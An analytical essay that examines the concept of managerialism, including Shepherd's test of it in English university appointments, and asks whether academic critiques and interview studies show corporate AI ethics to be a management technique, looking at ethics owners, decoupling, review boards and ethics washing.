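# Managerialism and the Critique of Corporate AI Ethics as a Management Technique

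## What is managerialism, and does it describe real organisations?

Managerialism is the belief that general management methods can run or improve any organisation, and that managers should therefore hold authority in it. Its believers see little difference between the skills needed to run an oil rig, an advertising agency and a university, and they treat knowledge of drilling, advertising or teaching as secondary. *The Language of Managerialism* (Klikauer, 2023) gives these three examples; the economist John Quiggin made the same point in 2003 with a university and a car company. "Managerialism" is mostly a critics' word, and people who hold the belief are more likely to think of it as common sense.

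*Confronting Managerialism* (Locke and Spender, 2011) defines management as the activity of "getting things done in organizations through people". A critic of managerialism can accept that a hospital needs somebody to draw up rotas and budgets, and still doubt that a supermarket executive could run the hospital or should overrule its doctors.

Writers agree on little beyond that. In *Managerialism: An Ideology and its Evolution*, Doran (2016) reviewed the competing definitions and found that writers tend to build their verdict on managerialism into how they define it. Their claims also vary widely in scope, from who holds power inside a company to what a society is made of.

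### Managers as a caste

The historian Robert Locke (2009), in *Managerialism and the demise of the Big Three*, describes managerialism as a takeover in which a group called management entrenches itself in an organisation and deprives owners and employees of the power to make decisions, including about pay. The group justifies the takeover by citing its education and its exclusive possession of the knowledge needed to run the organisation efficiently. Locke and J.-C. Spender, a former business school dean, kept this definition in their joint book and called the group a professional caste.

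Locke and Spender's story is mainly American. After the Second World War, the leading business schools took up operations research, the mathematical modelling of decisions, which had proved itself in wartime. Economists trained in similar methods followed. Meanwhile, large companies split into divisions, which a head office supervised through balance sheets and income statements. Locke quotes the accounting scholar H. Thomas Johnson on the result: by the 1970s, managers came mostly from accounting and financial control, moved between companies with little regard to industry, and believed they could make decisions without knowing the firm's products, technologies or customers. This is an example of the oil-rig belief in real firms. Japanese companies, by contrast, hired people for their ability to absorb the company's ways, trained them in-house, rotated them through jobs and filled senior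 posts from within. Locke and Spender use this contrast, and a similar one with Germany, to explain why Detroit's car makers lost ground.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of managerialism, though. Locke traces Japanese practice to rice farming, the way teachers run classrooms and a relative indifference to shareholders, any of which might explain much of the difference. Locke and Spender warn against crediting American managers with the postwar boom, since one can cite many other causes. The same caution should apply to blaming them for the decline.

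Another problem is that the part of the definition about owners losing power fits the 1950s and 1960s best, the period Locke and Spender look back on most kindly. Doran describes a shift from the 1970s onwards, when investors gained the upper hand over executives and companies began to pay executives in shares. Locke and Spender themselves write of managers living under the "tyranny" of stock market valuations after 1980.

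Doran goes further and reads their book as itself managerialist, because it divides managers into good and bad and asks for the good ones to have more protection from shareholders. This seems partly fair. Locke and Spender do approve of German principles that let directors resist shareholders' demands. But Stewart Clegg reports in *Managerialism: Born in the USA*, a review of their book and one of Klikauer's, that they also want something like German codetermination, in which employees share in governing the company, and want all stakeholders to have power over the appointment and pay of chief executives. It would be odd for a book promoting managers' interests to propose these changes.

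### From the company to the whole society

In his 1993 book *Managerialism: The Emergence of a New Ideology*, the American philosopher Willard Enteman argued that advanced industrial societies have come to treat organisations as the basic units of society. In contrast, individualists think a society consists of persons, while others think it is a single whole, greater than its parts.

Glover (2000), in *Managerialism*, a review that covers the book, describes organisations as acting through their managements. On this account, the direction a society takes results from managements' dealings with one another, rather than from workers' needs, consumers' demands or the will of the people. Individuals have little influence except through groups that represent their interests. Government works the same way, because the managers of its legislative, executive and judicial units deal with each other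 and with the managers of corporations and associations. Enteman concludes that managerialism describes these societies better than capitalism, socialism or democracy does, but he does not approve of it. Doran quotes him as unable to find "sufficient moral warrant" for such an order, and he would prefer "an aggressive form of democracy", possibly with referendums, to keep managers in check.

This thesis is logically separate from the one about oil rigs, because managers could settle everything important in a country by bargaining among themselves and still be useless outside their own industries. Enteman's thesis is also hard to disprove. An election that forces a change of policy should count against it, but political parties are organisations with managements, so a determined reader can always redescribe the result as another transaction among managers.

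Thomas Klikauer, a management scholar at Western Sydney University, combines Locke's takeover with something like Enteman's scale. On his definition, managerialism joins management's generic tools and knowledge to an ideology. With this combination managers establish themselves in companies, public institutions and society, and deprive business owners, workers and civil society of all decision-making powers. They justify it by superior ideology, expert training and knowledge that nobody else has. He condenses the account into a formula:

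Management + Ideology + Expansion = Managerialism

Klikauer's formula for managerialism, which combines management, ideology and expansion, works better as a short history than as an equation, since its terms are not quantities. Management began as a set of techniques for running factories. Ideology, for Klikauer, is a worldview that a dominant group passes off as neutral truth, with competition and efficiency among its staples. Expansion is the spread of the techniques, together with the worldview, into parts of life that were never businesses.

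A single shareholder vote that removes a chief executive is a counterexample to the word "all" in the definition. Clegg made a broader criticism in a review of Klikauer's 2013 statement of the theory. He found the account so totalising that it treats managerialism as one enormous thing that absorbs everything, with a history that runs towards a fixed end and "rarely touches on comparative detail". Lodewijks (2013), in *Thomas Klikauer, Managerialism*, admired the scholarship but thought the book needed more cases. The book's charges against managerialism, as Lodewijks lists them, include mad cow disease and the Holocaust, the latter as an application of managerial principles.

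Klikauer does not really dispute the lack of cases. He presents his article *What is managerialism?* (2015) as theoretical rather than empirical, and describes the 2023 book as a work of abstraction. Such a book is legitimate, but it is not evidence of what organisations are like. Spicer (2024), in *Critical Management Studies*, lists "empirical light-touchism" among the faults of the wider academic field that criticises management. Klikauer's concept has not narrowed with time either. Klikauer (2025), in *The Ideology of Managerialism*, names twelve ideas that shape managerialism, among them profits, economic growth, quantification, short-termism and environmentalism, and almost any large organisation would show traces of at least one.

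### Management or the free market?

People blame managerialism for much that they could as easily blame on neoliberalism, the doctrine that free markets distribute goods and services better than governments do. Klikauer distinguishes the two by their guiding principles, the free market for neoliberalism and managerial technique for managerialism. He counts seven policies in neoliberalism's political programme, including deregulation, privatisation, welfare cuts and opposition to unions. Managerialists care less about any of these than about having institutions run like corporations.

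Shepherd (2017), in *Managerialism: An Ideal Type*, makes the same distinction and adds that the two have different origins. Neoliberalism comes from economics and starts from the individual, while managerialism comes from management theory, above all Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of 1911, and starts from the organisation. Shepherd applies the distinction to New Public Management, the scholarly name for the public service reforms that governments began in the 1980s, classing competition between providers, purchasing contracts and consumer choice as neoliberal, and strategic planning, performance indicators and stronger line managers as managerial. Britain's Griffiths Report of 1983 is a fairly clear example of managerial reform, since it brought general managers into the National Health Service, which remained a public body.

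Managerialism and neoliberalism have often appeared together in practice, and the sociologist Kathleen Lynch calls managerialism the "organisational arm of neoliberalism". But the two doctrines do not obviously fit together, because neoliberals distrust central planning and managers claim to be good at planning. Evidence for one is also not automatically evidence for the other. For example, a university that has to compete for students is under market pressure, but its managers may or may not think they know better than its professors.

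### Testing the belief in English universities

*Expansive and Focused Concepts of Managerialism in CMS* (Jaros, 2018) divides the critics into two groups (CMS is critical management studies, the field that Spicer reviewed). Writers with an expansive concept treat managerialism as an ideology that dominates society. Jaros puts Klikauer, Enteman, and Locke and Spender in this group, though Locke and Spender's international comparisons make them an awkward fit. Writers with a focused concept agree that the ideology exists and does harm, but ask what limits it.

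Scholars disagree about what limits managerialism. John Hassard and Michael Rowlinson, who are Marxists, think the need to make a profit determines most of what managers do, whatever they believe. Paul Thompson, a labour process theorist, thinks government policy on matters such as training, minimum wages and trade alters the effects, so that they differ from country to country. Persson and Karlsson (2026), in *Against Managerialist Research*, define managerialism as an ideology that raises management's goals and values to universal status, and see it as aligning workers' identities with those goals. Mats Alvesson and Hugh Willmott had earlier argued that employees are not passive consumers of the identities managers design for them, and Jaros cites a study of teacher training in Macau that supports their view. The programmes tried to turn teachers into "entrepreneurs", which worked on some,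 but more experienced teachers with a Confucian outlook resisted and used the training for other purposes.

Jaros admits that his sorting is impressionistic, and he did not code the literature systematically. He also thinks the expansive writers serve the field's practical mission better, because they write with passion and know who the enemy is. His argument is about campaigning, but the focused approach is better for finding out whether a given organisation is managerialist, because it allows for the possibility that the organisation is not very managerialist.

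Shepherd supplies a way of getting such an answer. The method is to build an ideal type, Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model that a researcher holds up against real cases. Shepherd's model has five tenets:

1. Management is important and a good thing. If only organisations were better managed, better performance would follow.
2. Management is a discrete function, which separates the people who plan the work from the people who do it.
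3. Management is rational and value neutral. Managers define the problem, gather data, compare solutions and choose the best one, without taking any group's side.
4. Management is generic, so what works in one sector will work in another.
5. Managers must have the right to manage, even over people whose work they could not do themselves.

For public bodies, there is a sixth claim, that private-sector methods are superior. The claim that managers should have authority seems to depend on the others. If managers had interests of their own, or if their skills did not transfer between organisations, it would be harder to justify a general manager overruling a specialist.

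Shepherd applied the model to the appointment of deputy and pro vice-chancellors, the senior team under the head of a British university. The study covered pre-1992 English universities, which had university status before the former polytechnics gained it. Some had begun to fill these posts by open external competition, and Shepherd wanted to know whether this was a symptom of managerialism, which academics commonly say has pervaded their institutions. Shepherd took a census of everyone in these posts, surveyed managers one level below online, and conducted over 70 interviews with vice-chancellors, registrars, pro vice-chancellors, lower managers and headhunters. For each tenet, Shepherd chose signs to look for.

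| Tenet | Signs in the appointments | Found? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important and good | Universities see the posts as important | Yes |
| | They give priority to attracting the best candidates | Yes |
| | They interpret the role more managerially | Partly |
| Discrete function | Holders manage full time | Partly |
| | Management skill and experience are the main criteria | Mostly not |
| | Universities value management training | Partly |
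| Rational and value neutral | Merit counts rather than seniority | Mostly not |
| | Decisions are rational and value neutral | No |
| Generic | Experience from any sector counts | No |
| | Suitable people from other occupations can compete | No |
| Right to manage | Holders have authority and scope to act | Partly |
| | Power rests on position rather than expertise | Partly |
| Private-sector methods superior | Universities adopt private-sector hiring practice | Partly |
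| | They value private-sector candidates | No |

Shepherd reads this as significant evidence for the first and fifth tenets, that management is a good thing and that managers must have the right to manage. Vice-chancellors and their deputies had come to accept management as necessary, and many of the deputies appointed through open competition did not expect to return to academic work. But almost all the people in these posts were still career academics. Universities hired headhunters, as private companies do, but treated private-sector experience as irrelevant and did not regard even their own professional administrators as credible candidates. Selection involved internal politics and the protection of status, and it shut out other occupations. Shepherd calls the result "academic-managerialism" and concludes that pure managerialism was less pervasive, at least in these appointments, than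 academics say.

There are reasons for some caution about this result. The model has no scoring rule, and Shepherd counts the right to manage as well supported although both of its signs were only partly present. The test of neutrality also fails to separate whether management is value neutral from whether people believe it is. Politics in an appointment panel is good evidence that management is not value neutral, but the panel members may sincerely believe that it is. The study also covers only one kind of post. The same universities were recruiting specialist managers from other sectors to run their professional services, so a study of those jobs might well have found more faith in transferable skills.

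Even so, only Shepherd's version is precise enough to test as it stands, because it divides the belief into tenets that can be tested separately. Locke and Spender's could be tested by comparing firms that differ in little besides how they choose managers. Enteman and Klikauer would first have to specify what data would show that managerialism did not dominate a society. In the English universities, managers gained authority over academics, although hardly anyone involved in choosing them thought that management skill transfers from one kind of organisation to another. Managers' authority is therefore weak evidence of managerialism in the full sense, and a critic who applies the word to an organisation needs to show which of the tenets people there hold.

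## How do the critics say companies turn AI ethics into management?

Two studies argue that technology companies turn ethics into one more thing to manage. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, read public statements of principle, while Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed employees whose job was to put ethics into practice. Both studies followed a series of scandals, which Green (2021) recounts in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. In 2018, for example, journalists revealed that the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from Facebook users without their permission, and that Google was working on software to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Companies responded with principles, advisory boards and ethics teams.

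### Seven statements of principle

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark used frame analysis, a method for studying which problems and solutions the writers of a text present as common sense and which they leave out. Greene marked passages with codes such as "expertise" and refined the codes as he worked, and the other two reviewed the results for shared themes and exceptions. They were looking for what the sociologist Gabriel Abend calls a moral background, the unstated assumptions about what ethics is and how it works behind particular moral claims. For instance, two people who disagree about whether a hiring algorithm is fair might both assume that an engineer can measure fairness.

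The seven statements date from December 2015 to May 2018. Their sources were:

- the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that includes Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft
- OpenAI, at that time a nonprofit
- Axon, a maker of police weapons and body cameras, which had just set up an ethics board
- the Center for Humane Technology, which former technology insiders founded
- FATML, a series of research meetings on fairness and accountability in machine learning
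- academics and practitioners in Montreal, who wrote the Montreal Declaration
- human rights organisations, which wrote the Toronto Declaration.

Only Axon was an ordinary company with products to sell. The study is therefore better evidence about a public conversation in which companies played a large part than about companies themselves.

Greene and colleagues found seven themes, including these four. The drafters assumed that AI concerns all human beings similarly and that experts can measure its harms objectively. They treated AI as inevitable but also as shaped by human values. They thought wide consultation made a decision legitimate, even without a commitment to act on what people said. They wanted systems that people can inspect and understand, and saw this as part of what makes a machine moral.

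The fifth theme is expert oversight. The drafters mostly wanted technical experts to settle ethical questions, followed by lawyers. The Partnership on AI, for example, planned to engage "experts" separately from "other stakeholders", who ranged from individual users to large corporate customers. Greene and colleagues comment that "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." Some drafters defined expertise more broadly. Axon's board, for instance, included criminologists, privacy researchers and police officers.

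Critics also say the drafters scrutinised design but not business decisions. The Center for Humane Technology attacked companies for making money by capturing people's attention, but it mostly proposed design changes, many of which companies had already adopted. The Montreal group asked about the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, then answered with a principle about developing AI that promotes justice.

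The last theme, "better building", follows from this. If nobody may question the business, the only ethical course left is to make the product better. Greene and colleagues illustrate what this excludes with a dispute over facial recognition. After researchers found that the technology worked badly on people of colour, Microsoft announced that it had improved performance across skin tones. Nabil Hassein, a technologist and organiser, asked whose interests a system that reliably identifies Black people would serve, a question that improving the system does not answer. Similarly, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said it would be "naive and counterproductive" to say that the police shouldn't have new technologies, and made clear that the ethics board could not veto Axon's plans.

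### Is not building ever an option?

Greene and colleagues put this last claim strongly. They write that no statement offers "not building" as an alternative, that only the Toronto Declaration gestures towards it, and that there are no other red lines for states or companies. The documents show that this is not quite right.

*The Toronto Declaration* has a clause under which companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of rights violations is too high or impossible to mitigate. This is as weak as Greene and colleagues say. But the declaration is firmer with states and sets red lines for them. They "must refrain" from using discriminatory tools or requiring companies to use them, and should also refrain from using "black box" systems in high-risk contexts if nobody can hold those systems to meaningful standards of accountability. The declaration even suggests that states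 give affected groups "decision-making power" in design and testing, which doesn't fit the theme of expert oversight either. Its poor fit with a theory of corporate ethics is perhaps unsurprising, since Access Now and Amnesty International prepared the text, according to Access Now's launch announcement, *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). In the wording now on the declaration's website, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, companies "should not deploy" such a system.

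The Partnership on AI also committed itself to opposing the "development and use" of technologies that would violate human rights, and Greene and colleagues quote this commitment and call it a red line. A defender of Greene and colleagues could reasonably reply that the clauses above are about using systems, and that a company could obey them all and still build whatever it liked, but this commitment covers development too.

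OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a harder case. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Greene and colleagues quote the phrase about such projects, but describe OpenAI as collaborating on them and leave out the promise to stop competing. Whether to compete is a basic business decision, so the promise counts against their claim that the drafters never scrutinised business decisions. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about building, because OpenAI would still be helping another project build AGI.

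OpenAI's newer principles, which Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles*, omit the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI and others must solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a passage Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The heads of an AI company will now publicly discuss not building, though as a last resort, and better building remains the default.

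Seven documents are a small sample in any case. Green cites two larger reviews, of 84 and 36 documents, in which researchers found that drafters around the world had converged on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy. This makes a shared moral background more plausible, but it doesn't show that the drafters had rejected the option of not building. Green repeats the claim about "better building" but supports it by citing Greene and colleagues' own paper. Public statements are also weak evidence of conduct, since a company can drop a product without having any principle on the subject, or ignore the principles it has.

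Greene and colleagues hold the statements to a demanding standard. They compare them with movements for social justice, such as prison abolition and workplace democracy, and conclude that their moral background is closer to conventional business ethics. A reader who doesn't share those movements' aims could accept this description without finding it damning. Greene and colleagues grant that the drafters made an important concession by accepting that values enter into design, since many people in Silicon Valley held that technology is neutral. But they worry that companies have heard the critics and turned their criticism into something the critics might not recognise.

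### The people who own ethics

Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied what happens to such criticism inside companies. They call the people responsible for coordinating ethics work across an organisation "ethics owners", after the corporate use of "own" for this kind of responsibility. They interviewed 17 people and drew on documents and fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners. All 17 worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Two were outspoken employees without supervisory responsibilities, and the rest were team leaders or principals with some responsibility for ethics.

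One ethics owner, at a business software company, had to turn the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients. At almost every meeting that Metcalf and colleagues attended, ethics owners discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual personnel reviews. Nearly all of the interviewees said that outside pressure was a main reason for their jobs. This puts them in an awkward position, because outsiders object to how the industry works and the company asks them to deal with these objections by the industry's usual methods. Metcalf and colleagues fear that companies will therefore decide too early what can count as ethics. They describe three "logics", or sets of assumptions, that would lead to this.

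Meritocracy is the belief that successful people owe their success to ability and so deserve their influence. In Silicon Valley, people often treat success in engineering as a sign of ability in other fields, including ethics. Interviewees spoke of trusting engineers to work through hard questions. Some presented engineers as best placed to judge whether a possible harm was realistic, which also left engineers free to dismiss it. A company that relies on individual judgement can blame an individual when something goes wrong.

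Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant told the researchers that a company won't have an issue with its AI if it has curated its data, checked for fairness, reduced bias and kept good records. But a check for defects will miss many of the most stubborn social effects, because they come from products that "work exactly as intended", as Moss pointed out at a 2020 seminar reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020).

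Market fundamentalism is the belief that an unrestricted market will find and reward the best solutions. Ethics owners felt they could not introduce practices that hurt the company's profits. One argued that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". An executive worried that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules that didn't really exist. But some people wanted to change the market itself, for example through regulation.

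Metcalf and colleagues do not say how many of the 17 interviewees held each belief, and they have no comparison group from another industry. Some interviewees rejected the beliefs. One engineer said that the industry claims to be a meritocracy but is not, although such bluntness was rare. The interviews are good evidence that ethics owners run into these beliefs at work, but not of how much the beliefs determine what companies do.

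### Two ways for ethics procedures to go wrong

Metcalf and colleagues take the first danger they describe from Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan examined the communications between NASA's engineers and managers before the launch and concluded that they had acted responsibly and rationally, following their procedures for assessing risk. When they found evidence of a problem, such as damage to the seals in the booster rockets, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each judgement made the next one easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

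In a technology company, senior leaders would treat ethical problems as legal, financial or reputational risks and decide how much risk the company can bear. If the damage from a mishap fell within that limit, the company would carry on. After enough similar mishaps, nobody would regard them as a warning. Metcalf and colleagues think technology companies are in one respect worse placed than NASA, which had defined losses it would not tolerate, such as loss of life. The companies have no such formal boundary and reward people for breaking rules.

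The analogy is plausible, but Metcalf and colleagues do not trace a series of ignored warnings through any company's records, as Vaughan did at NASA. To show that risk procedures can backfire, they cite research from finance by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin on chief risk officers and risky derivatives. They also count a "red team" mentality, in which employees look for ways to abuse their own company's product, among the practices that resemble NASA's. This seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because a red team looks for warnings and would add to the problem only if managers kept filing its findings and launching the product anyway.

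The second danger is what they call "blinkered isomorphism". Institutional isomorphism, a term from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, is the tendency of organisations in the same field to grow alike, partly by copying one another. Copying can spread good practice if everyone can see what works, but technology companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, and they don't address biases they have found in their own products until somebody challenges them publicly. Other companies see the scandals and the white papers, blog posts and new ethics initiatives that follow. They copy these responses, prepare for the kind of disaster that has already made the news, and end up with the same blind spots about everyday harm. One engineer said that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

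Metcalf and colleagues first say that companies seldom share their successes, but later worry that companies publicise only successes and play down failures. Both could be true, since a company may advertise its new ethics office and keep quiet about a product it cancelled. This silence makes it hard to measure what ethics owners achieve. When an ethics owner stops a product before launch, the public usually doesn't find out, so outsiders will tend to underrate the effective ones. Stanford HAI reports that Moss later proposed a partial remedy, in which ethics owners would write detailed case studies and discuss them in meetings that the press department does not vet.

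Metcalf and colleagues concede that business as usual can be ethical, and they see no reason to doubt that people in these companies want to do good, ethical work. They also think it makes some sense to present ethics as a difficult technical problem, because ethics owners need help from engineers and managers, who are used to such problems. One interviewee said of the new processes that "at least it's something", and Metcalf and colleagues thought it too early to know whether such efforts would make companies more ethical. Their study identifies ways in which ethics programmes might fail, but does not measure how often they do.

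### Is this managerialism?

Neither group of critics argues in terms of managerialism, so any connection with it is an inference rather than one of their findings. Shepherd's tenets are one way to check that inference.

Corporate AI ethics fits well with managerialism's claims that management is value neutral and that its methods are generic. Risk accounting turns an ethical problem into a neutral calculation, and the measure of ethics that ethics owners wanted for personnel reviews is much like a performance indicator. Some interviewees hoped that large companies would develop tools and processes that even small start-ups could adopt, whatever their product. Ethics owners have likewise borrowed checklists, red teams and codes of conduct from other fields.

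The claim that managers must have the right to manage fits much less well. The drafters whom Greene and colleagues studied wanted technical experts in charge, and many of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees trusted engineers to judge harms. Believers in meritocracy, like believers in managerialism, think that ability proved in one field carries over to others, but they give engineers the role that managerialism gives managers. One interviewee said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics passes from data science and engineering managers to boards, senior executives and general counsels. That would be a move towards managerial authority, though one interviewee's account is weak evidence for it.

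Unlike a general manager in Shepherd's model, ethics owners often have little authority to make people follow a process. A senior research leader explained that if an ethics process looks like a roadblock without value, people won't follow it, "because they don't have to".

Market fundamentalism fits better with neoliberalism, which Shepherd separates from managerialism. It also limits what managers can do, since ethics owners cited the market as a reason they could not act. Lynch (2014), in *New Managerialism*, treats neoliberalism and managerialism as parts of one project. Market fundamentalism would fit managerialism better on that view, but only because the definition of managerialism would then include the market.

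In the companies that Metcalf and colleagues describe, people have a good deal of faith in transferable methods, but the ethics owners who apply them cannot make anyone comply. Shepherd found almost the reverse pattern in English universities. What the critics describe therefore fits the term "management technique" but mostly doesn't fit "managerialism."

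## Does evidence from inside companies support the critics?

Later studies support the critics on one main point, that people who work on ethics inside technology companies usually can't make anyone change a product. But these studies also describe reviewers, mostly in health care and finance, who can stop a product.

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies or offices and what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, and Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two forms. In the first, the policy has little to do with daily practice, as when a company announces fairness reviews and nobody carries them out. In the second, staff carry out every review but the products become no fairer. The second form is harder to detect because the company can show an inspector records of completed reviews.

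"Ethics washing" is more of an accusation. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed the published definitions and found that some depend on a company's intentions and others on its behaviour. They based their own on behaviour because outsiders can observe it: a company is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics but doesn't act in ways that sufficiently match. A company could therefore be ethics washing even if its leaders are sincere, but not if it makes no ethical claims, however badly it behaves.

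### Persuasion in place of authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Most ethics workers found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but they had no authority to require changes and little support from senior leaders. They had to persuade people one at a time, so Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs".

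Three features of the companies made this difficult. First, power lay with product managers, who controlled budgets and schedules and were under pressure to launch. Teams often came to the ethics workers after they had trained a model, when a serious change would delay the release. Second, the companies rewarded what they could measure. One former intern had the job of proving that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and never saw anyone produce that proof. Third, the companies constantly reorganised their teams, so ethics workers lost the relationships their influence depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

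Some interventions did work. Ethics workers had good experiences when a team consulted them while it was still designing the product. One worker avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product, which everyone could support. Several interviewees gave an example in which the right solution was not to use AI for a feature. So "not building", which Greene, Hoffmann and Stark found missing from public statements, does at least come up in private. A few interviewees worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, where a committee had to review and approve any "sensitive" use. They mostly liked this system.

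However, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes staff who lack authority and make progress by appealing to regulation and product quality, but end up with a narrow version of ethics. Bias is easy to present as a defect when it makes a product less accurate, but it is much harder to present harm that way when the product causes it by working well.

The interviews also suggest that people lower in the company carry the risk. One man left a company where he had started the ethics programme because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and would have had no protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

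A director who did not work on ethics said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was "well-managed", so such issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. This is one man's remark, but it is close to the managerialist belief that good management is what an organisation needs.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore lean towards people with grievances, or it may miss those with the worst stories. In a much smaller check, Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company.

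These findings show decoupling fairly clearly, but they don't show that ethics work is a sham. Ali and colleagues reject the simple charge of ethics washing because ethics workers do get some changes made, though inconsistently. Other studies commonly find the same lack of authority. Ruster's literature synthesis, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists "power to act" among four common barriers.

### What engineers and managers say

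Engineers report much the same problem. *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) analyses interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. All the participants knew about harms and had concerns but could not act on them, which the paper calls "ethical awareness without ethical agency". One said of these concerns, "I think none of them get raised."

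Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins give five reasons. Responsibility is split up, so engineers far from the end user feel little of it. Companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes. Leaders reward speed over rigour, and commercial pressure wears down people's motivation. Finally, companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements they have no training to make. The study calls the result "compliance theatre", in which governance tools signal responsibility without providing it.

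The study's conclusion that more ethics training for engineers will not fix the problem seems too strong, since one of its own five reasons is that engineers lack training. More plausibly, training would achieve little while the other four conditions remain. Engineers also have an obvious motive for describing themselves as concerned and their employers as the obstacle. The director who saw no need for a fairness team would not fit the category, so it probably doesn't cover everyone who builds these systems. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey, according to the University of Manchester's announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

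Hiring figures give some support to the idea that compliance is displacing ethics. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce. Ethics-focused roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles concerned with compliance and regulation came to dominate. These are shares, so they don't show how many ethics jobs disappeared. Compliance officers may also get more done than ethicists because they have laws to enforce.

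Managers have to justify spending money on AI ethics and governance. In *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Berente and colleagues (2025) studied managers from several sectors and sorted their reasoning into two kinds drawn from research on corporate social responsibility. Value-driven reasoning starts from moral commitments, while instrumental reasoning treats governance as a way to meet business goals. They found that neither is sufficient alone and recommend that managers combine them.

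This is a qualitative study of how managers think, so it can't show that companies whose managers combine ethical and business reasons build safer products. Two of the five researchers work at IBM, which has an interest in the idea that ethics and business fit together. The advice is sensible where the two kinds of reason agree, but Metcalf, Moss and boyd worried about cases where they conflict, and a manager who holds both still has to decide which to follow.

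### Boards that can say no

An algorithm review board is an internal committee that examines an organisation's algorithms before or during use. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, nonprofits and universities. Eight reported having such a board. Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead: both finance boards and three of the four health boards. The boards in government and technology could only advise.

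Among the boards with power, one health board decided by majority vote, another required unanimity, and the finance boards worked by consensus. A low-risk model at one financial firm could get approval almost instantly, and a complex one might take up to a month. At one health organisation, full approval could take more than a year.

When Hadley and colleagues asked what made internal governance succeed, ten interviewees mentioned integration with existing bodies or methods, such as legal audit and risk management, and six mentioned support from leaders. Thirteen mentioned tension with profit, the most common obstacle. Two people, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise on review even when it was expensive.

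Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their only evidence is what interviewees told them. Nearly all the interviewees struggled to say what success would look like. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, but those counts would be just as high at a company that carried out its reviews diligently and to no effect. One health board counted the problems it had caught before deployment, which is much better evidence that reviews work. The sample is also tiny, and people who volunteer to discuss responsible AI may come from organisations that take it unusually seriously.

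### Telling a serious ethics office from a symbolic one

Biddle and colleagues offer outsiders a way to judge an ethics office. They call an office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not actually do so, however thoughtful its members are. They argue that an office escapes this description if and only if it has power, which requires three things:

- it copes with uncertainties that matter to the organisation, such as how regulators or the public will react to a product
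- the organisation can't easily replace it
- it is central, meaning that its work connects with other units' work and that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation.

Biddle and colleagues propose questions that a journalist or regulator could ask about a company's ethics office. They include whether the office issues specific requirements, whether it can refuse approval and has ever done so, and whether other units consistently comply. Further questions about budget, staff and freedom to criticise are meant to identify offices that have power but too few resources, apply their principles only when convenient, or help to cover up misconduct. If a company advertises its ethics office but will not answer, Biddle and colleagues count the refusal as some evidence of ethics washing.

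The critics' own example is an external council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later. It would have met four times a year to give advice that Google could ignore. The council is almost too easy a case to test the critics' argument. Axon's ethics board is a better test because it lasted four years and produced decisions to examine.

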